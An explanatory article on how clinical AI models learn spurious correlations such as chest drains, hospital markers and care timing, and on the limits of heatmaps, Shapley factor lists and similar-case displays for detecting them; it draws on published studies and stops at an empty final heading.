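# Detecting spurious correlations in clinical AI recommendations and justifying an override

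## What a spurious correlation is and how it enters a clinical recommendation

Clinical AI systems are computer models that take in a patient's data and return a diagnosis, a risk score, or a suggested treatment or test for a clinician to act on. The output is an AI recommendation as long as the clinician still makes the decision. Image classifiers work on X-rays, scans and tissue slides. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) mentions a commercial product that draws a box around each suspected fracture. Risk scores use a patient's record to estimate the likelihood of future events such as death or a return to hospital. Language models read and write text, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) includes summarising records and supporting decisions among their uses.

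Clinical AI models learn from past cases, which include details other than signs of the disease. Many chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) also show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. The drain therefore predicts the diagnosis, although it did not cause the collapse and is absent before treatment. A link like this is a spurious correlation. It holds in the training data, but not because of the disease, so it can fail elsewhere. If a model relies on the link for its output, the link is a shortcut. A model may ignore a spurious correlation, so finding one in the data does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as other names for the same phenomenon.

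### How training produces shortcuts

To train an image classifier, developers label thousands of images, for example as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". The model assigns each image a probability. A formula called the loss function measures the gap between the probability and the label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights in small steps to reduce this loss. The loss doesn't depend on why a probability is right, so the model can reduce it by using anything in the image that helps predict the label, whether that is the edge of a collapsed lung or a plastic tube.

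Newer models have the same problem. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that large pretrained image models also pick up features like drains, and that nothing then prevents a classifier built on top from using them. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, describe a "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to settle on the easiest feature that works for the task. This bias favors drains, which are easier to see than a small pneumothorax.

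Ordinary testing does not catch this, because developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so the correlation is as strong in the test set as in the training set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. Shape and position fitted the training pictures equally well, so nothing in those pictures indicated which one the developers intended the network to use.

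More data of the same kind does not reliably help, since large collections also carry systematic biases. Testing on data from elsewhere helps but is still uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173.

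Clinical text contains similar cues. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, name note templates, section headers and repeated boilerplate, which can correlate with a patient's death because of how a particular ward writes its notes. *CARE* (2026) studies medical language models whose training rewards only the correct final answer. When the researchers added irrelevant symptoms and noise to exam questions, performance fell by 15.3% for a model trained this way, 13.3% for a model without that training, and 3.8% for one whose training also checked that the answer agreed with the stated reasoning. The paper attributes the first model's fall to keyword matching, which is reasonable, though extra symptoms could also mislead a model that was weighing the right evidence.

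### A worked example: 1,000 chest X-rays

In a hypothetical set of chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 show a collapsed lung. Of those 100 patients, 80 already have a chest drain, and so do 18 of the other 900.

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

A model that detects only drains would flag 98 images, 80 of them correctly, and clear 902, 882 of them correctly. Its accuracy would be 96.2% (962 of 1,000). Yet it would miss all 20 patients with an untreated collapse, the ones an alert could have helped. They are too few to lower its accuracy much. Even a model that answered "no collapse" for every image would score 90%.

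The example is close to a real case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had one.

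They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. (The pure drain detector above would score 0.89 overall.) Since 0.77 is well above chance, the network had probably learned something about lungs as well as drains. Averages still hide failures of this kind in newer systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some models that process images and text together fail on particular findings.

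In the table, 82% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 2% of those without. Kina and Petersen explain that training pushes a model's probabilities towards these frequencies, so the model overestimates the probability of a collapsed lung in patients with a drain and underestimates it in patients without. They trained a standard network on X-rays in which 75% of the collapsed lungs came with a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together. On images where they did not, its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing, because the network mostly ranked patients with a drain and no collapsed lung above patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. Correcting the output probabilities separately for patients with and without drains raised this second AUC to 0.73, so the network did contain evidence of the disease, but the drain had outweighed it.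 The test set held only 100 images, but ten training runs gave nearly the same figures.

### The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented the best-known shortcut in medical imaging. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

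The pooled model scored 0.931 on a test that mixed Mount Sinai and NIH patients, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Models trained at just one of those hospitals did about as well on their own patients (0.802 and 0.750). For patients from these two hospitals, pooling made a clear difference only on the mixed test, where telling the hospitals apart improves the score. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any images, gave 0.861.

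A separate network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from either hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

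These findings show only that the pneumonia model could have used which hospital a patient came from, not that it did. To test this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia and the model's performance changed as a result.

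Retellings have somewhat exaggerated the case. Geirhos and colleagues write that the model predicted well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which is hard to reconcile with its AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai, where all the X-rays came from the same hospital. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures for that site are imprecise. However, using data from a single hospital does not prevent spurious correlations. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients.

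### The risk model that rated asthma as protective

The other classic case involves no images. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a visible weight.

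A third method produced readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the data because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that relied on a model's low-risk prediction could have sent these patients home.

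The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and knew several ways to remove that pattern. They gave up on the networks because they worried about similar patterns that nobody would notice. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could see its weight and change it. Nobody confirmed by inspection that the networks had learned the pattern, and no patient was harmed. Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, using a newer type of model that shows each factor's effect as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care.

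Testing at other hospitals might never have exposed the asthma problem, since those hospitals presumably also rush patients with asthma to intensive care. The correlation stops holding when someone uses the score to decide who gets that care. Caruana (2022) later wrote in lecture slides that the same model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment.

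### Wrong answers, shortcuts and legitimate predictors

A wrong recommendation does not by itself show that a model used a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network for hip fractures, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are hard to see, which is enough to explain why a model misses more of them, even without a misleading cue.

Conversely, a model can reach the right recommendation by a shortcut. The drain detector is right about all 80 treated patients, but it gives their doctors no information they didn't already have from the drain. Mu and Chen argue that even a correct warning has limited clinical value if it rests on something like a note template, because a clinician cannot justify escalating life support or starting palliative care on that basis. As the 96.2% figure shows, a run of correct answers is little reassurance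 that a model isn't using a shortcut.

A predictor that is not a cause can still deserve trust. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for the risk that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, and its strongest predictors were counts of recent hospital visits. One patient with 19 admissions in the past year got a predicted risk of 93%. Admissions reflect an illness that keeps bringing the patient back, so any doctor would take them into account even though they do not make people ill. A more useful test than causation is why the link holds, and whether that reason applies to this patient and this decision. The count of admissions meets this test. The link with the drain does not hold for patients who are still untreated, and the link with asthma stops holding once the score determines treatment.

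Some predictors fall in between. The pneumonia model assigned lower risk to patients who had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a routine blood test, apparently because doctors tend not to order it for people who look well. A missing result is a useful predictor for as long as doctors keep ordering the test this way.

### Following, overriding and explaining

Suppose the drain detector clears one of the 20 untreated patients. A doctor who would have spotted the collapse alone but accepts the all-clear shows over-reliance, also called automation bias. A doctor who sees the recommendation and decides to act against it makes an override. Here the override is correct, but the model also clears 882 people who have no collapse. Treating one of them for a collapsed lung would be a false override, which is an override of a correct recommendation. Under-reliance is the wider term for rejecting or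 ignoring correct recommendations.

Even if a doctor is certain that the model relies on a shortcut and only detects drains, that doesn't show that a patient it has cleared has a collapsed lung. The model is still right about such patients 882 times out of 902. The doctor has learned only that its recommendation adds nothing to what the presence or absence of a drain already shows.

Many systems display an explanation next to the recommendation, such as a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the parts of the image calculated to have most affected the output), a list of weighted factors, similar past cases, or written reasoning. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can have either property without the other. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the lung will satisfy a radiologist even if the drain drove the result.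 One that highlights the drain looks absurd but may be more informative. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that heatmaps rarely separate what drove a prediction from what merely correlates with it, and that the danger is greatest when the heatmap matches clinical intuition.

A clinician usually has only one patient, one recommendation and perhaps one explanation to judge from. Can they tell from these whether a shortcut produced the recommendation? If they suspect one, what would justify acting on that suspicion, given that the recommendation may still be right?

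## Which shortcuts a clinician can see in one patient's case

Whether a clinician can spot a shortcut depends first on what the cue is. A chest drain is easy enough to see that non-experts made the drain labels that come with *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022). Other cues are in the patient's chart, and some are in the image but no human reader can perceive them. Boland and colleagues distinguish cues in one area of an image from cues spread throughout it. A person can point to a cable or a tube, but not to a slight change of texture across the whole image.

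### Objects in the image

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

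The classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink (17 false alarms), 45.8% with ink (58) and 97.2% after the ink was cropped out (3). It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 in the other two sets. Since the moles were the same, the ink is the likely reason for the extra false alarms. The classifier did better on the cropped photographs than on the ones that never had ink, so cropping must have helped in some other way besides removing the ink. The ink pushed scores towards melanoma, so a doctor who sees it has more reason to doubt an alarm than an all-clear.

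Text on an image can also serve as a shortcut. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) reports that some COVID-19 classifiers relied on the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side on an X-ray. Clinicians can see this letter but can easily overlook it because side markers are routine.

### Age, sex, race and weight

A clinician usually knows the patient's age, sex and weight, but not whether they affected the recommendation. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested whether race and sex affected the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers presented 286 radiology cases under eight combinations of race and sex and collected 123,552 answers, an average of 18 per model for each version of a case. With a basic prompt, they found ten significant differences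 in accuracy between racial groups. Accuracy was lower for Black patients in four of the ten, which is too few to establish much of a pattern. When the models were asked to reason step by step, there were no significant differences. A clinician who asks once about one patient can't detect such differences, because finding them requires comparing many answers.

Image models can pick up these attributes even if nobody enters them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation reached an AUC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on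 race.

The same model's miss rates differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Some of these gaps are imprecise, including the largest (24.1 points), which was for a finding with only 102 images. The gaps also don't prove that the model used sex as a cue, since a disease can be harder to see in one sex.

### Traces of care in the record

Hospital records show what staff did and when, as well as the patient's condition. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted survival three years later. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those.

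Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient, so the time of a test can help predict survival. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% for a low count and 91.4% for a high one.

A model that receives the whole record can learn from such traces. In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2019) gave a network 13,233 variables from intensive-care records without selecting among them. With 48 hours of data, it predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.86. They found that a visit by a priest was "highly indicative of mortality", as were recorded resuscitation instructions and the assignment of consent to a next of kin. The paper does not report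 how much the priest's visit contributed to the AUC.

A clinician can find all three events in the chart. But they often happen because somebody already thinks the patient may die, so the model's prediction partly reflects the staff's own opinion. Abgrall and colleagues warn that the predictions could go wrong if visiting patterns changed. That could happen, for instance, if a hospital began sending a chaplain to every new patient.

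The timing of tests is harder to notice than a priest's visit, and it still matters in current models. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 laboratory measurements. Its developers acknowledge that doctors test sicker patients more often and that the pattern of missing tests may itself be informative.

### Signals that people cannot see

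In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to recognise fractures and 19 other facts about the patient and the visit. The networks identified the scanner model almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. They recognised fractures (0.78) about as well as they recognised whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79).

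To find out what the fracture network depended on, the researchers built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike.

| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department and other hospital factors | 0.52 |

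In the last set, the network did little better than chance. It had been predicting fractures mostly from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them. One limitation is that the team shrank the images and reduced each to ten numbers, which may have erased the fine detail of a fracture. A radiologist can look up which scanner took an X-ray, but cannot see that a network is responding to traces the scanner left in the pixels.

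Race is an even clearer case. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Predictions from body mass index alone had an AUC of 0.55, and predictions from a list of the patient's diagnoses had an AUC of at most 0.61.

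*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, describes a search for the source of the signal. The team divided chest X-rays into nine squares. The AUC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they blanked out, and a single square from the top row alone gave 0.87 or 0.88. Networks also detected the signal in images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers never identified the feature responsible.

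A network trained only to detect disease also contained enough information to recognise Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. As with hospitals in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, this shows that a diagnostic model could use race, but not that it does. Banerjee and colleagues argue that if a model did use race and misclassified every Black patient as a result, radiologists could not tell from the images.

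### Accurate without the lungs

Researchers can expose some hidden cues by deleting the part of the image a doctor would need. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The researchers trained networks on full images, on images with the lungs blanked out, and on images showing only the lungs. They blanked out the lungs either along their outline or with a rectangle that covered much of the chest.

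Even with the whole rectangle missing, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. Networks trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs.

A radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 of the test images. The resident found two of the 35 instances of the conditions in the images without lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This is one reader and a small sample, but the gap between the resident and the networks suggests that the networks were using information radiologists do not use.

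Whatever cue the networks used did not carry over to another hospital's X-rays. On a US collection, the networks trained on images with the lung rectangle removed scored between 0.52 and 0.58. The networks trained on full images also did much worse there, at 0.56 to 0.72, so the missing lungs were only part of the problem.

Masking results can be hard to interpret. Fluid collects at the edge of the lungs, so some of it can remain visible after masking. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that models did worse when they saw only a tightly cropped lung area, and suggests that the crop removed useful diagnostic context. Removing a shortcut could have caused the same drop in accuracy.

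A model can also pass a masking test and still use a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The networks were near chance without the disc (AUC 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask) and reached 0.78 with only the disc, as one would hope. The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs alone, and the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was responding to apparent disc size, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma but is found in the same region a doctor would want the model to use.

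### Two models and three patients

Even when the cue is visible, a shortcut is hard to recognize from one patient's case because it is a pattern across many cases. Suppose a hospital has one scanner in the emergency department and another in an outpatient clinic, and most patients with a broken hip go to the emergency scanner. A model that relies on this shortcut reports a fracture whenever the image comes from the emergency scanner, instead of detecting the break itself.

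| Patient | Scanner | Hip | Sound model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Emergency | Broken | Fracture | Fracture |
| Ben | Clinic | Intact | No fracture | No fracture |
| Cara | Clinic | Broken | Fracture | No fracture |

The doctor has only one of these models and doesn't know which. Both models give the same results for Ana and Ben, and only Cara's result differs between them, because she has the disease without the cue.

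Cara's result is not conclusive either, because even a sound model makes mistakes. Suppose the sound model detects 90% of fractures and correctly clears 95% of intact hips. The correct answers for Ana and Ben then have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 under the sound model and 1 under the shortcut model, so they barely favour either model. If the model misses Cara's fracture, that result has a probability of 0.10 under the sound model and 1 under the shortcut model. It is ten times as likely under the shortcut model, which is real evidence of a shortcut. But if her fracture is so faint that a sound model would miss half of those like it, the miss is only twice as likely under the shortcut model.

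The doctor also needs to know that Cara's hip is broken, which is still uncertain when the recommendation arrives. Both models would output "no fracture" for most clinic patients' X-rays. The miss becomes evidence only after a later scan shows the break, too late for the first decision about Cara.

Badgeley and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. When they applied their matching test to another team's hip-fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99, but they had fewer factors to match on. They needed hundreds of patients to tell the two networks apart.

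### Strange cues that are real signs

A clinician who distrusts every unfamiliar cue will reject some good advice. Networks can read glaucoma from the optic disc, but in earlier work cited by Sourget and colleagues, models also did well with the disc removed from the images. Those models may have used a shortcut, or they may have found a real sign outside the disc, because glaucoma also damages nerve fibres elsewhere in the retina.

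Clinicians routinely use proxies. Agniel and colleagues point out that bacteria make a patient ill, not the high white cell count, but doctors use the count because it is available sooner than a culture. The researchers see the hour of a test as another proxy, for things that are hard to measure, and object to treating it as noise. For 127 of the 210 tests that patients had taken at least twice, a model with both results and timing predicted survival better than a model with either one alone.

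Abgrall and colleagues add that doctors prescribe paracetamol and rely on MRI without fully understanding how either works, and often use intuition when deciding whether to admit patients to intensive care. Their example of a useful but unexplained model is an index that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. It uses features of the arterial pressure wave that have no simple physiological explanation.

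A clinician can therefore question an unfamiliar cue in the same way as asthma or past admissions, by asking whether its link to the outcome holds for this patient and this decision. A priest's visit may help forecast deaths across a unit, but it is a bad reason to withdraw treatment, since the visit may only reflect the staff's belief that treatment was failing.

### What a clinician can check at the bedside

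A clinician can most easily check whether a suspect cue is present. Ink, tubes and text appear in the image, and the chart shows the patient's age, the time of each test and who visited. Finding a cue shows that a shortcut was possible, but a clinician who finds none has ruled out only the cues they thought of and could see.

Sometimes a clinician can also check whether the advice would change without the cue. A dermatologist can photograph a mole before marking it, or crop the ink out and run the image again. Someone using a language model can resubmit the case without the patient's race, preferably several times because answers vary between runs. Only this kind of test lets a clinician learn much from a single patient, because it compares two versions of the same case. If only the ink changed and the score moved, the model responded to the ink. The test does not show which score is right,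 and it is harder to interpret if the edit removed something else. Deleting a patient's age, for example, also removes a legitimate risk factor.

A third check is whether the patient differs from the people the model was tested on. Cara differs from them if nearly all the fractures in the test set came from the emergency scanner. Clinicians need the developer's documentation to check this. Abgrall and colleagues list what clinicians should know about a model, including its target population, the origin of its data and the conditions in which it performs worse.

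A clinician cannot tell from one case whether the model generally relies on a cue, how often it fails in similar patients, or whether an invisible signal, such as traces the scanner leaves in the image, affected the score. The clinician also cannot tell how much of the recommendation is new information. For example, a clinician may suspect a fracture because the patient is 85 and has just fallen, and grow more confident when the model agrees. If the model inferred the patient's age from the X-ray and used it in its score, the clinician has counted age twice.

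Badgeley and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this double counting reduces accuracy. Patient facts alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.79. Adding the image model's output as if it were independent evidence raised this to 0.84, and a model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86. So on average, the advice helped even a reader who could not tell what it was based on, though less than it could have.

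## Checking heatmaps, factor lists and similar cases for signs of a shortcut

Clinicians can rarely tell from one recommendation what the model relied on, but many systems display an explanation beside it. Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that separate software calculates them for a trained model that wasn't designed to be readable. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as logistic regression, whose weights are visible. Heatmaps, lists of weighted factors and displays of similar past cases are calculated differently, so they fail in different ways.

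### Heatmaps

A gradient heatmap starts from the model's score for a diagnosis, for example 0.90 for a collapsed lung. Software works backwards through the network to calculate how much brightening each pixel slightly on its own would change that score. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.002, its gradient is 0.2. The software drops any minus signs, which leaves |∂F/∂x| for pixel x and score F, and shows the largest values in the strongest colour.

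The gradient measures exactly how the model's score responds to tiny changes in the image, but not how it responds to large ones. Once a drain has pushed the score close to its maximum, making the drain slightly fainter hardly changes the score. The drain can then look unimportant even though deleting it would change the diagnosis.

Other methods modify the calculation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three of them alongside the plain gradient:

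- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image (50 in their tests), each with random noise added.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image brightens from black to its real appearance, then multiplies each pixel's total by its brightness. A black pixel always gets zero, which is awkward when the sign of disease is dark, like the air around a collapsed lung.
- Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network.

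All four show where the score was sensitive, not what the model detected there. Colour over the upper chest could mean the model detected the edge of a collapsed lung, a drain or a rib. In the glaucoma experiment by Sourget and colleagues, the network responded to how large the optic disc appeared, so a heatmap that marked the disc would have looked reassuring. A cue that covers the whole image, such as the traces a scanner leaves, has no specific location for a heatmap to mark.

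### Factor lists

Many factor lists use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here, the players are the individual items in the patient's data, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP is the best-known software for calculating them.

Suppose a fracture model uses only the patient's age and the scanner, and its average prediction is a 10% risk. It predicts 70% for an 85-year-old on the emergency scanner. To estimate its prediction from age alone, the software fills in the scanner from other patients' records and averages the resulting predictions. Say this gives 20%, and the same method gives 40% from the scanner alone.

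| Order in which the facts come in | Age adds | Scanner adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 points | 50 points |
| Scanner first | 30 points | 30 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 points | 40 points |

The two values add up to 60 percentage points, the whole gap between 10% and 70%. Ten factors can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software usually approximates the average.

A doctor would see the shortcut in this list, because the scanner counted for twice as much as age. A list could also have exposed the asthma pattern. But this works only if the cue is one of the named inputs and the reader knows enough to find it odd. When a cue is spread over many related inputs, as it could be in the intensive-care network built by Deasy and colleagues, each input gets a small share that is easy to miss. The list also doesn't explain why a factor predicts the outcome. Amann, Vetter and colleagues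 (2022), in *To explain or not to explain*, warn that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes.

SHAP can also explain an image with a heatmap. It divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the output changes.

### Similar cases

A similar-case display shows past patients who resemble the current one, according to some calculation. One such calculation, the influence function, estimates how much the model's error on this patient would change if developers removed one training case and retrained the model. Actually retraining it for every case would take far too long, so the software uses a formula:

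influence = −∇ℓ(patient)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training case)

Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the model's weights must move to change the loss on that case, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The estimate is large when fitting the training case better would also noticeably change the error on this patient.

Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated them for a simpler model trained to imitate the original. The two models' outputs correlated at 0.87. The cases shown were therefore the ones that influenced the simpler model rather than the original.

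The display also doesn't show which shared feature made the cases influential. If a patient has a drain, the display might show five past patients who all had a collapsed lung and a drain. The five matching diagnoses look like support for the recommendation, and the doctor has to notice the drains unaided.

### Tests on models with a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-ray. To find out whether explanations would help her, the team trained models with shortcuts they had planted. They used hand X-rays that show a child's stage of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put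 the tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

They then checked whether each model used the cue by calculating a "spurious score." They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the linked class, added the cue, and measured how often the output changed to that class. If adding the tag changes the output to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 hand X-rays, the score is 0.90. The team treated a model as relying on a shortcut if a score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class. This is the same test as photographing a mole with and without ink, but on many images.

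The team scored the visual similarity between heatmaps from the two kinds of model. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range of scores across the four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays.

| Situation | What the team compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Shortcut model's heatmap with an ideal one marking only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
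| Unknown cue | Shortcut and sound models' heatmaps on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Shortcut and sound models' heatmaps on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

When the cue was a tag that appeared in the image, the heatmaps marked it fairly well. They failed to mark the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

The second row represents a user who doesn't know the cue and sees only images without it. High similarity there means the shortcut model's heatmaps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method gave a dependable warning. However, three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so by their scale the two models' heatmaps did look different. That difference is little help to an engineer or doctor who doesn't have a model without the shortcut for comparison.

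The third row matters most to someone who has just seen a heatmap highlight a tag. Heatmaps from the model that didn't rely on the shortcut moderately resembled those from the shortcut model, because both often marked the tag. Guided Backpropagation was the best method for marking a known tag but also the worst for false alarms.

The team also tried a method called TCAV. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and the software measures how strongly the model's score responds to that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but it missed the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. Testing the concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the finger joints and the wrist, did not reveal the tag.

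Similar cases had a related weakness. For an image with the cue, shortcut models retrieved more training images with the cue than sound models did, which helps a user who is looking for it. But more of their top cases also came from the correct class, which made the shortcut models look more trustworthy.

### Two hundred people rate dog-breed models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. Fifty-one participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The participants were not clinicians judging patients. The table gives the median ratings.

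| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Similar cases | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned did not clearly reject the shortcut model, whichever explanation they saw. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt. Among people who had been warned, only those shown concept scores rejected it. Those shown similar cases gave every model a 3.

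Explanations helped little unless the user already knew which cue to look for, and even then only one type of explanation worked. A radiologist who has read about chest drains is like the warned group, but no one can warn her about cues that haven't been discovered yet.

The study has clear limits as evidence about medicine. A radiologist knows far more about X-rays than most people know about dog breeds, and might find a highlighted tag stranger than these participants did. But she also has a patient to diagnose and much less time to think about the model.

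### Heatmaps that mark cues the model ignores

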